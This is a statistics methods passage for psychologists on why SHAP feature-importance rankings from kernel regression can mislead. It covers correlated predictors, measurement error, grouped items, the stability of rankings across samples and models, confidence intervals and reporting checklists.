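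Lavelle-Hill, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Handbook for Psychologists*, used a simulation to show how correlated predictors affect different explanation methods. They consider a predictor's importance harder to establish in machine learning than in traditional statistical models. Henninger, Debelak and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for psychological research*, simulated teaching examples with random forests and neural networks. They showed that correlated predictors can change both how relevant a predictor appears and the apparent shape of its effect, and that interpretation methods detect interactions only in some situations. They still consider the methods useful for describing complex relationships if researchers interpret the results critically.

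*Explaining Person-by-Item Responses using Person- and Item-Level Predictors via Random Forests* simulates test responses with 16 predictors. When the predictors were practically uncorrelated (0.003), importance scores, partial dependence and accumulated local effects agreed well with the true values, particularly in larger samples. Agreement was generally lower at a correlation of 0.4, which is common between questionnaire scales. The simulation did not include SHAP, so it shows only that related methods have the same difficulty with correlated predictors.

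### More than one true order

Researchers can also count a ranking as wrong in a simulation because they compared it with a different kind of importance from the one it measures, as in some of the earlier tests of marginal and conditional SHAP. *Disentangled Feature Importance (2025)* averaged results over 100 simulated datasets of 2,000 people. When the predictors had a correlation of 0.2, every method identified the important predictor in a linear model. At a correlation of 0.8, the importance measured by leaving a predictor out and refitting shrank. For two standardised predictors with correlation r, of which only one has an effect, with slope β, the importance of that one is β²(1 − r²), so it falls from 96% of β² to 36%. The paper counts this fall as a distortion, but it correctly shows how much accuracy a researcher would lose without that predictor.

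Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, recommend matching each method to the kind of importance it estimates before testing the method. They note that these kinds generally coincide only in special cases, such as additive models with independent predictors. In one of their examples, the outcome is the product of two independent standard normal predictors, Z and W, plus noise. A third predictor, Q, correlates with Z but has no effect of its own. The table shows what the rankings would be if the correlation between Q and Z were 0.8 and SHAP values were computed for the true function.

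| Kind of importance | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gained from the predictor alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy gained beyond the other two | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley share of the accuracy | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Average absolute marginal SHAP value | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

Z and W play identical roles in the equation, but only marginal SHAP gives them equal, nonzero importance. W's Shapley share of the accuracy is twice Z's because Q can partly replace Z but nothing can replace W. More data would not remove this difference, because it is not an estimation error.

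### Differences in spread

Even with independent predictors and a perfect model, a SHAP ranking need not follow the order of the slopes. Suppose each extra hour of sleep per night raises life satisfaction by 2 points, and each extra hour of exercise per week raises it by 1 point. Students' sleep has a standard deviation of 0.5 hours and their exercise one of 2 hours. If both are normally distributed, the average distance from the mean is about 0.80 standard deviations, and the bars are

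sleep: 0.80 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.80

exercise: 0.80 × 1 × 2 = 1.60

Exercise has half the slope and a bar twice as long, because students differ more in how much they exercise.

The slopes do not establish the true order of effects, because their order depends on the units. If the researcher measures sleep in hours per week, as with exercise, an extra hour of sleep adds only 2/7 of a point, and exercise has the steeper slope. The SHAP bars stay the same. They measure how much the existing differences between students contribute to differences in the predictions.

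Standardising the predictors makes the slopes agree with the bars, because one standard deviation of sleep then corresponds to 1 point and one of exercise to 2 points. It does not change the bars in a linear regression without a penalty, but in a kernel regression it changes the model. Without standardising, exercise would contribute 16 times as much as sleep to the average squared distance between two students, so a model with a common bandwidth could hardly distinguish students by how long they sleep. Standardising is therefore usually sensible, but the ranking still depends on how much the predictors vary in the sample.

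A ranking can understate the effect of a rare condition. For a yes/no predictor that applies to a share p of the sample, the average distance from the mean is 2p(1 − p). If 5% of students are recently bereaved and this lowers their satisfaction by 5 points, the bar is 0.095 × 5 = 0.48. If half of the students live alone and this lowers their satisfaction by 1 point, the bar is 0.50. Living alone ranks higher, although bereavement lowers satisfaction five times as much for each student affected.

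For practical advice, it is more useful to compare changes that someone could bring about. If one programme could add half an hour of sleep per night and another could add an hour of exercise per week, each would raise satisfaction by 1 point, so the longer bar for exercise would give the university no reason to prefer the exercise programme. This calculation requires the slopes and a realistic size for each change, and it assumes that the slopes are causal.

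### Measurement error

*Predictive factors of Black American emerging adults' psychological flourishing* (2026) notes that psychological measures often include error. A scale's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.5, half of the variation is random error.

Suppose loneliness and family support have equal effects on life satisfaction and are independent. The researcher measures loneliness perfectly and support with a reliability of 0.5. A support score that is one point above average now indicates, on average, only half a point more real support, so the best-fitting slope is half the true slope. The error also increases the standard deviation of the scores by a factor of √2. The bar for support is therefore

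0.5 × √2 = 0.71

times the bar for loneliness. In general, error multiplies the bar by the square root of the reliability. A perfectly measured predictor with three-quarters of the effect would outrank support. A larger sample or a more flexible model would not help, because the best possible prediction from a noisy score is less sensitive to that score.

The comparison gets worse if the predictors are correlated. If real loneliness (scored so that high values mean less of it) and real support have a correlation of 0.5, the loneliness score contains some of the information about support that the noisy support score has lost, and the best-fitting model uses that information. Per standard deviation, the slope for loneliness rises from 1 to 1.29 and the slope for support falls to 0.61, so the bar for support is only 0.47 times as long as the bar for loneliness.

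A numerical example illustrates Del Giudice's warning about better-measured variables. If a single question has a reliability of 0.3, twenty similar questions have a combined reliability of about 0.90 by the standard formula. If a survey used twenty such questions for loneliness and one for family support, the bar for support would be 0.58 times as long as the bar for loneliness, even if loneliness and support were independent and equally important.

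Measurement error shrinks interactions more than separate effects. If two independent, normally distributed scales each have a reliability of 0.7, the contribution of a separate effect shrinks to 0.84 of its true size, but the contribution of their product shrinks to 0.70. Reliable scales are therefore especially important for researchers who choose kernel regression to find interactions. Dividing a bar by the square root of the reliability corrects it only for linear effects of uncorrelated predictors. For a typical survey, it is better to report the reliabilities next to the ranking and to treat the low rank of an unreliable scale as inconclusive.

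### Several items for one construct

Questionnaires often measure the same construct with several similar questions. Suppose anxiety and loneliness are independent and each changes life satisfaction by 1 point per standard deviation, while sleep changes it by 0.3 points. The researcher enters loneliness and sleep as single scores, but enters anxiety as four almost identical items. If the model divides the effect of anxiety equally among them, each item has a slope of 0.25. Loneliness then has a bar of 0.80, sleep 0.24 and each anxiety item 0.20. All four anxiety items rank below sleep, although the effect of anxiety is more than three times as large.

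In a Gaussian kernel regression, the four items also change the model. Two students who differ in anxiety differ on all four items, so the difference enters the squared distance four times. This has the same effect as giving anxiety half the bandwidth of loneliness. The fitted function can bend more sharply as anxiety changes, and the penalty restrains it less.

Linear ridge regression shows the second effect most simply. For standardised, independent predictors, it shrinks a true slope of 1 to n/(n + λ) if the predictor appears once. If four identical items share the effect, their slopes add up to n/(n + λ/4), because spreading an effect over several items reduces the sum of squared slopes, which ridge regression penalises. If λ equals n, the slope for loneliness, which has one item, is 0.5, and the total for anxiety, which has four, is 0.8. Anxiety as a whole therefore looks more important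 than loneliness, although each anxiety item, with a slope of 0.2, looks less important.

The simplest solution is to average the items into one scale score before fitting the model. Anxiety then counts once in the distance and gets a single bar, which is usually more reliable than the bar for any one item. But the average would hide a real difference between the items, such as worry affecting life satisfaction when restlessness does not. A researcher who wants to keep the items separate can standardise them and multiply each by ½. Equal differences on all four items then add as much to the squared distance as the same difference on one unscaled item, though SHAP still divides the credit among the four.

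Another option is to fit the model with separate items and report importance by group. *Self-reported binary gender prediction from personality traits* (2026) clusters traits by their correlations, sums the mean absolute SHAP values in each cluster and compares the resulting rankings between models. *Peer Relationships Are a Direct Cause of the Adolescent Mental Health Crisis* (2025) instead uses permutation importance, shuffling all the predictors in a domain together, on the grounds that a predictor's importance falls when a correlated one is added.

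Adding up the bars in a group can overstate the group's importance. If a model gives two nearly identical items slopes of 1 and −0.5, their bars are 0.80 and 0.40, which add up to 1.20. But the two contributions mostly cancel for each student, and together they move the prediction by only 0.40 on average. Noise also inflates the totals of large groups. Ten independent, irrelevant predictors with bars of 0.05 each would add up to 0.50. It is better to add the signed SHAP values for each student first, and then average the absolute totals. For the ten irrelevant predictors, this gives 0.16 if their contributions are normally distributed.

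Researchers can also treat each group as a single player in the Shapley formula, so that its predictors are always known or unknown together. This prevents marginal SHAP from combining one student's answer to an anxiety item with another student's answers to the other three. It also reduces the computation, because thirty scales in six groups require 64 values of v(S) instead of over a billion.

The choice of predictor groups can determine which group ranks first. *Organizational trust in the workplace* (2026) ranks ten groups of predictors of trust among 899 Ecuadorian workers. The table shows the first six.

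| Predictor group | Average absolute SHAP value | Fall in AUC when scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.835 | 0.126 |
| Cognitive cynicism | 0.790 | 0.055 |
| Organisational climate | 0.516 | 0.024 |
| Affective cynicism | 0.168 | 0.007 |
| Age range | 0.054 | 0.002 |
| Behavioural cynicism | 0.040 | 0.000 |

Job satisfaction ranks first by both measures. But treating the three dimensions of cynicism as one group gives a combined SHAP value of as much as 0.997, which would put cynicism first. The total would be lower if the dimensions' contributions partly cancel for individual workers. It is defensible to treat the dimensions either separately or as a group, since they are related but distinct.

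Cickovic and Serafino also recommend reporting importance by group when predictors are correlated, but acknowledge that defining meaningful groups can become a research task. Psychologists have an advantage here because the theory behind a questionnaire often specifies which items belong together. They can use it to define the groups before seeing any SHAP values, so the ranking cannot influence the grouping.

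## Whether the same ranking would appear again

A researcher who repeats a SHAP analysis can get a different ranking if KernelSHAP samples different groups of predictors, the background data contain different people, the study recruits different participants, or the researcher chooses another model that predicts about equally well. The table shows how to measure the effect of each.

| Source of change | What to repeat | What to keep the same |
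|---|---|---|
| Sampled groups of predictors | KernelSHAP, with newly sampled groups | Model, participants and background data |
| Background data | SHAP, with a new draw of background people | Model and participants, with every group evaluated if possible |
| Participants | The whole analysis on other people, including the choice of bandwidth and penalty | The plan of the analysis |
| Choice of model | SHAP, for each model with similar accuracy on new data | Participants, background data and value function |

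After each repetition, the researcher can record how many of the top three predictors recur and how often one predictor ranks above another.

### Why repeating only the SHAP step is not enough

Suppose 300 students report their loneliness, anxiety and life satisfaction. Loneliness and anxiety, the two predictors, are standardised and normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.6. Each additional standard deviation of loneliness lowers satisfaction by 2 points, and each additional standard deviation of anxiety lowers it by 1.5 points. The combined effect of everything else has a standard deviation of 5 points. The researcher fits an ordinary linear regression, which is kernel ridge regression with a linear kernel and no penalty. If the estimated slopes are exactly right, the mean absolute SHAP values are 1.60 for loneliness and 1.20 for anxiety.

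Repeating the SHAP step would hardly change this result. For a linear model, KernelSHAP gives the same values whichever groups of predictors it samples, because a sum with one term per predictor fits v(S) exactly. Drawing a new set of 100 background people typically shifts their mean score on a predictor by 0.1 standard deviations, which lengthens that predictor's bar by about 0.5%.

A new sample of 300 students changes the slopes themselves. With n for the number of students, σ for the 5 points and r for the correlation, the standard error of the difference between the slopes is

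√( 2σ² / (n(1 − r)) ) = √( 2 × 25 / (300 × 0.4) ) = 0.65

The true difference is 0.5, so anxiety would rank above loneliness in about 22% of new samples. A thousand repetitions of the SHAP step would not reveal this, because they would all use the same two slopes. If the four sources act independently, their variances add up:

Var(total) = Var(groups) + Var + Var(participants) + Var(model)

Repeating the SHAP step estimates only the first two terms, and here they are close to zero.

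Resampling the people whose predictions SHAP explains has the same limitation if the model stays fixed. In *$\phi$-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) propose a table that adds uncertainty estimates to a SHAP ranking. They select the top predictors by average absolute SHAP value, fit a linear regression to the model's predictions, and report the coefficients with confidence intervals and p-values. They also resample the explained cases to see how much the coefficients change. The table helps show whether predictions rise or fall with each predictor, which a bar chart omits. But its intervals describe one fitted model and, as Kim and colleagues warn, do not account for the ranking and selection of predictors. Even a model trained on randomly reassigned outcomes could produce small p-values, because the regression is fitted to the model's predictions, not the outcomes.

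In the loneliness example, resampling the 300 students without refitting the model gives a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.54 for the difference between the two bars. Refitting the model each time widens the interval to about −0.6 to 1.4.

### Sampled groups and background data

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions five times with different background data. They used 100 background cases each time, a common choice that *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes as arbitrary. The table gives their results for a neural network with randomly chosen background data.

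| Data | Predictors | Two runs have different top predictors | Five runs do not all agree on the top predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 borrowers | 10 | 42.9% | 67.7% |
| 988 loan applicants | 16 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| 392 women tested for diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 11.4% |

The first percentage is a share of all pairs of runs, and the second is a share of all people. The SHAP values changed little, but their order changed more, probably because many borrowers had several SHAP values of similar size.

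For the borrowers and the diabetes data, the software could evaluate every group of predictors, so any changes in the ranking should come from the background data. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 borrowers reduced the share of comparisons with different top threes from 49% to 19%. Using all 313 women in the diabetes training data as background practically eliminated the disagreement. The loan data had 65,536 possible groups, of which KernelSHAP evaluated at most 1,024. Even with all 790 training applicants as background, the top threes for neural networks differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons. The sampling of groups probably caused these differences, since the background no longer varied.

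The software's default of selecting ten predictors can add to the problem. Hwang and colleagues kept ten predictors per explanation in heart rhythm data with 278 predictors. Two explanations of the same prediction shared only about five of the ten, and the top predictor differed in 34% to 38% of comparisons.

These results concern single predictions, and averaging over many people removes much of the instability. In a linear model, a background mean that is 0.1 standard deviations too high halves the SHAP value of a student who scores 0.2 standard deviations above average, but it raises the feature's mean absolute SHAP value across all students by only 0.5%.

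A study from materials science supports this more favourable view of the ranking. In *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration*, He, Li and Gong (2026) used Gaussian process regression to predict the strength of a cement alternative from 3,053 published measurements. They computed KernelSHAP values with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background records, for four sets of 7 to 23 predictors. The lengths and order of the bars were very similar throughout. They averaged each ranking over ten random splits of the data, which would smooth out some of the variation a single analysis would show. Still, the background data are unlikely to be the main source of instability in a ranking from a kernel regression.

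*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that rankings were more consistent with larger backgrounds, and recommends using as many background cases as possible, perhaps the whole training set. The evidence comes from one dataset and one deep-learning model, but the advice is easy to follow with a few hundred students. For a Gaussian kernel, the exact method in *QuadraSHAP* removes the need to sample groups. With both steps, a researcher can eliminate the first two sources of change for a given set of participants.

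Setting a random seed makes the output repeatable but not more accurate. Replacing the background data with cluster averages can do the same. Hwang and colleagues found that 100 cluster averages gave nearly the same values on every run. For the borrowers, however, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For a decision tree, the figure was 89% with cluster averages and 6% with randomly chosen borrowers.

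### A new sample of people

The best test is to repeat the study with new participants. A researcher with only one sample can split it in half and run the whole analysis on each half. The halves share no participants, but each model has only half the data, so this test tends to understate the stability of the full-sample ranking.

Comparing rankings across rounds of cross-validation usually overstates how likely the same ranking is to appear again, because the training sets overlap. With ten rounds, any two training sets share 89% of their people. The ten random splits in the materials study have the same problem, since two of their training sets share about 80% of their records on average.

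Another option is a bootstrap, in which the researcher draws 300 students from the original 300 with replacement, repeats the analysis on them, and does this many times. In each draw, some students appear several times and about 37% not at all. If cross-validation of the kernel regression puts one copy of a student in the training part and another in the hidden part, a model that memorises individuals will seem to predict well. Cross-validation will then favour a bandwidth that is too small and a penalty that is too light. Keeping all copies of a student in the same part avoids this.

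Brain researchers have measured how well importance values agree between separate samples. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, predicted young adults' cognitive performance from the connections between brain areas. They measured the reliability of the models' weights with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if two samples give identical weights and close to 0 if the weights are unrelated. The intraclass correlation was below 0.3 with 400 people and below 0.4 with 800, although the predictions correlated with actual performance at 0.2 to 0.4. Comparing weights between rounds of cross-validation overstated their reliability.

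In *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, Jianzhong Chen and colleagues (2023) split their sample into halves of 2,600 participants and used several models, including kernel ridge regression. The regression weights were unreliable even at this sample size. The covariance between each predictor and the model's predictions, which also reveals the suppressor in the questionnaire example, was more reliable. Its reliability averaged 0.75 for cognitive measures, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health.

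The two studies differ on how reliability relates to accuracy. Tian and Zalesky found a trade-off between them when they varied the number of areas they divided the brain into. Jianzhong Chen and colleagues found that the traits their models predicted more accurately also had more reliable importance values. The second finding is more relevant to survey researchers, who usually have a fixed set of scales. It suggests particular caution about rankings from models that predict poorly.

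SHAP values differ from both weights and covariances. In a linear model with standardised predictors, though, the SHAP bars are proportional to the absolute weights, so unreliable weights will usually mean unreliable bars. The covariances are more stable partly because they depend less on how the model divides an effect among correlated predictors, but a SHAP ranking does depend on this. A survey with thirty scales has far fewer predictors than a brain scan with thousands of connections, so its ranking may need fewer people to become stable.

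A stable ranking can still support a wrong conclusion. In the simulation of subscription renewals, advertising would probably rank near the top in every large sample, although it had no effect.

### Models that predict equally well

Comparing the accuracy of models often cannot establish which of two correlated predictors should rank first. In the loneliness example, the correct model explains 28.3% of the variance in satisfaction. A model with the two slopes swapped reverses the ranking but still explains 27.7%. The researcher would need about 2,000 test students for the difference in squared error to reach two standard errors.

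In *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Sleep Quality in Patients with Multiple Sclerosis*, the three models have the same top predictor but different rankings below it. The researchers trained the models on 138 patients, using 28 predictors, and tested them on another 35 patients.

| Model | R² on test patients | First three predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.451 | Restless legs, disability, depression |
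| Random forest | 0.380 | Restless legs, depression, disability |
| Support vector regression | 0.336 | Restless legs, daytime sleepiness, diastolic blood pressure |

The choice of model also affects a broader conclusion of the study, that symptoms and features of the disease contributed more than cardiometabolic and inflammatory measures. Symptoms and disease features accounted for 67.5% of the total SHAP importance in the random forest but only 51.3% in the support vector regression.

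The three models may not be equally accurate, and 35 patients are too few to tell. The models' rankings may also differ for other reasons. Cross-validation chose a linear kernel for the support vector regression, so that model could not represent curves or interactions. The researchers explained it with KernelSHAP and the other two models with a method for trees. If they kept KernelSHAP's default selection of ten predictors, this could have shortened some of the bars for the support vector regression. Depression's rank could easily change with another sample, whichever model the researchers used, because only 12% of the patients had depression, or about 17 people in a training set of 138.

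The materials study is a better comparison because three of its models were almost equally accurate. With 23 predictors, Gaussian process regression had an average test R² of 0.940, a neural network 0.939 and boosted trees 0.937. The age of the material ranked first in all three, and the other leading predictors were largely the same, though in slightly different orders. Results for weak predictors differed more between models. Higher potassium oxide content raised the predicted strength in the neural network but lowered it in the other two. This suggests that a strong predictor can stay at the top when the model changes, but the order and even the direction of weak predictors may change.

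Researchers can test whether the same ranking appears again without switching to another type of model. They can keep every combination of bandwidth and penalty whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest, and compute a ranking for each. Fisher and colleagues proposed a more systematic version, in which researchers report the lowest and highest reliance on a predictor among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as the best one.

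### Confidence intervals for a bar

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* offers a confidence interval for the average absolute SHAP value in a population:

θⱼ = E|φⱼ(X)|

Here φⱼ is the marginal SHAP value computed from the true regression function, which gives the average outcome of everyone with the same scores. Two researchers who use different models would therefore be estimating the same θⱼ, and the interval does not describe the bar of any particular fitted model.

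Averaging the absolute SHAP values of a fitted model is not enough to judge whether the same ranking would appear again, because errors in the model carry over to the average and generally shrink too slowly as the sample grows. For example, the penalty in kernel ridge regression tends to lower the averages in every sample, and a bootstrap would not correct this.

The proposed method uses one set of people to estimate the regression function μ, the SHAP values φ and two correction functions, γ and α. It then takes pairs of people from a separate set. If the first person has scores X, and the second has scores X′ and outcome Y′, the pair contributes

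|φ(X)| + γ(X) [ψ(X, X′) − φ(X)] + α(X′) [Y′ − μ(X′)]

where ψ(X, X′) is the first person's SHAP value with the second as the only background person. The middle term corrects for errors in φ and the last for errors in μ. Because the absolute value has a corner at zero, the method replaces it with the smooth function |φ| tanh(β|φ|), and β grows with the sample so that the difference becomes negligible. The estimate is the average over all pairs, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side.

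The interval is valid in large samples if the outcomes are bounded, the participants are independent and the estimated functions converge fast enough. The hybrids that marginal SHAP creates must also be possible in the population and not too rare, which rules out the duplicated stress questionnaire and the ring of four types. The condition on rarity is demanding for questionnaire data, although the paper calls it mild. For two normally distributed predictors, it holds only if their correlation is between -0.5 and 0.5. For thirty, it holds only if less than a quarter of the variance in each predictor is explained by the other 29. Real scores have a limited range, so the condition can formally hold at higher correlations. But a few people with unusual combinations of scores would then strongly influence the estimate, and an interval from a few hundred students could be unreliable.

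The approach extends to kernel models, since a kernel regression can estimate μ if it converges fast enough. The paper also shows how to learn the SHAP values directly. With functions of limited roughness under a Gaussian kernel, the mean squared error of this method shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, provided that the true SHAP function belongs to this family and the other estimates are accurate enough.

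The usual normal approximation fails for a predictor with no influence, whose true SHAP values are all zero. The paper recommends setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it too wide for weak predictors. It leaves a general test of whether a predictor matters at all to future research. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) develops such a test within a family of kernel functions, but for predictors of how much people benefit from a treatment.

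*Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) derives confidence intervals and tests for a predictor's Shapley share of accuracy. When different algorithms were used to predict deaths in hospital, they gave similar estimates of these shares. The method suits researchers who want to know which scales carry information about life satisfaction, but its intervals do not apply to the bars in a SHAP chart.

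### Confidence in the order of two bars

The order of two bars can be less certain than their separate intervals suggest. In the loneliness example, the intervals are about 1.6 ± 0.6 for loneliness and 1.2 ± 0.6 for anxiety. If the errors in the two bars were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 0.42. It is actually 0.52, because a regression that attributes too much of the shared effect to loneliness attributes too little to anxiety. Such linked errors are likely to be common in surveys, where harmful experiences tend to occur together.

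The researcher needs an interval for the difference θ₁ − θ₂. The theorem behind the intervals for single bars expresses the error in each estimate as an average of one term per person. The researcher can therefore subtract one predictor's terms from the other's, person by person, and compute the standard error of the difference from the results. As a rougher check on the fitted bars, the researcher can refit the model on bootstrap samples and record the difference each time.

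A full ranking of thirty scales involves 435 such comparisons. If all the scales were equally important, about 22 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The researcher should therefore correct for the number of comparisons or test only a few that were planned in advance.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey provide a ten-item checklist for studies that explain predictions by dividing them among the inputs. They want researchers to report five choices, of which the two most relevant to SHAP are the value function and the reference. For marginal SHAP, the reference is the background data. The checklist is for explanations of single predictions, so a study that averages these explanations into a ranking should also report how stable the ranking is.

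Min, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote a checklist for psychologists because they found a "troubling lack of consistency" in what published studies disclose. Their paper, *Ensuring Transparency and Trust in Supervised-Machine-Learning Studies* (*Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*), covers data collection, preprocessing, model selection, evaluation, interpretation and code sharing. A third checklist, REFORMS, covers research based on machine learning more generally. It includes items on evidence of external validity and on the contexts in which researchers do not expect their findings to hold (see the accompanying *Guidelines for filling out the REFORMS checklist*).

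For a SHAP ranking from a kernel regression, a paper that follows this advice could report the following.

| Part of the analysis | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Kernel, scaling of the predictors, settings tried and chosen, accuracy on new people |
| Value function | Marginal, conditional or another version |
| Background data | Number of people and how the researcher selected them |
| Computation | Exact or sampled, number of groups, whether the default selection of ten predictors was off |
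| People explained | Number, and whether the model had seen them in training |
| New samples | Range of ranks for each predictor when the researcher resamples people and refits the model |
| Other models | Rankings from models or settings with similar accuracy |

Hwang and colleagues show how to present ranks as ranges. In their example, a neural network gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Over five runs, the applicant's savings ranked between first and fourth, and credit history between third and eleventh. No predictor was in the top three in more than three of the runs. A survey researcher could produce the same kind of table from refitted models. If loneliness ranked above anxiety in 78% of the refitted models in the loneliness example, the paper should not present loneliness as the clear top predictor.
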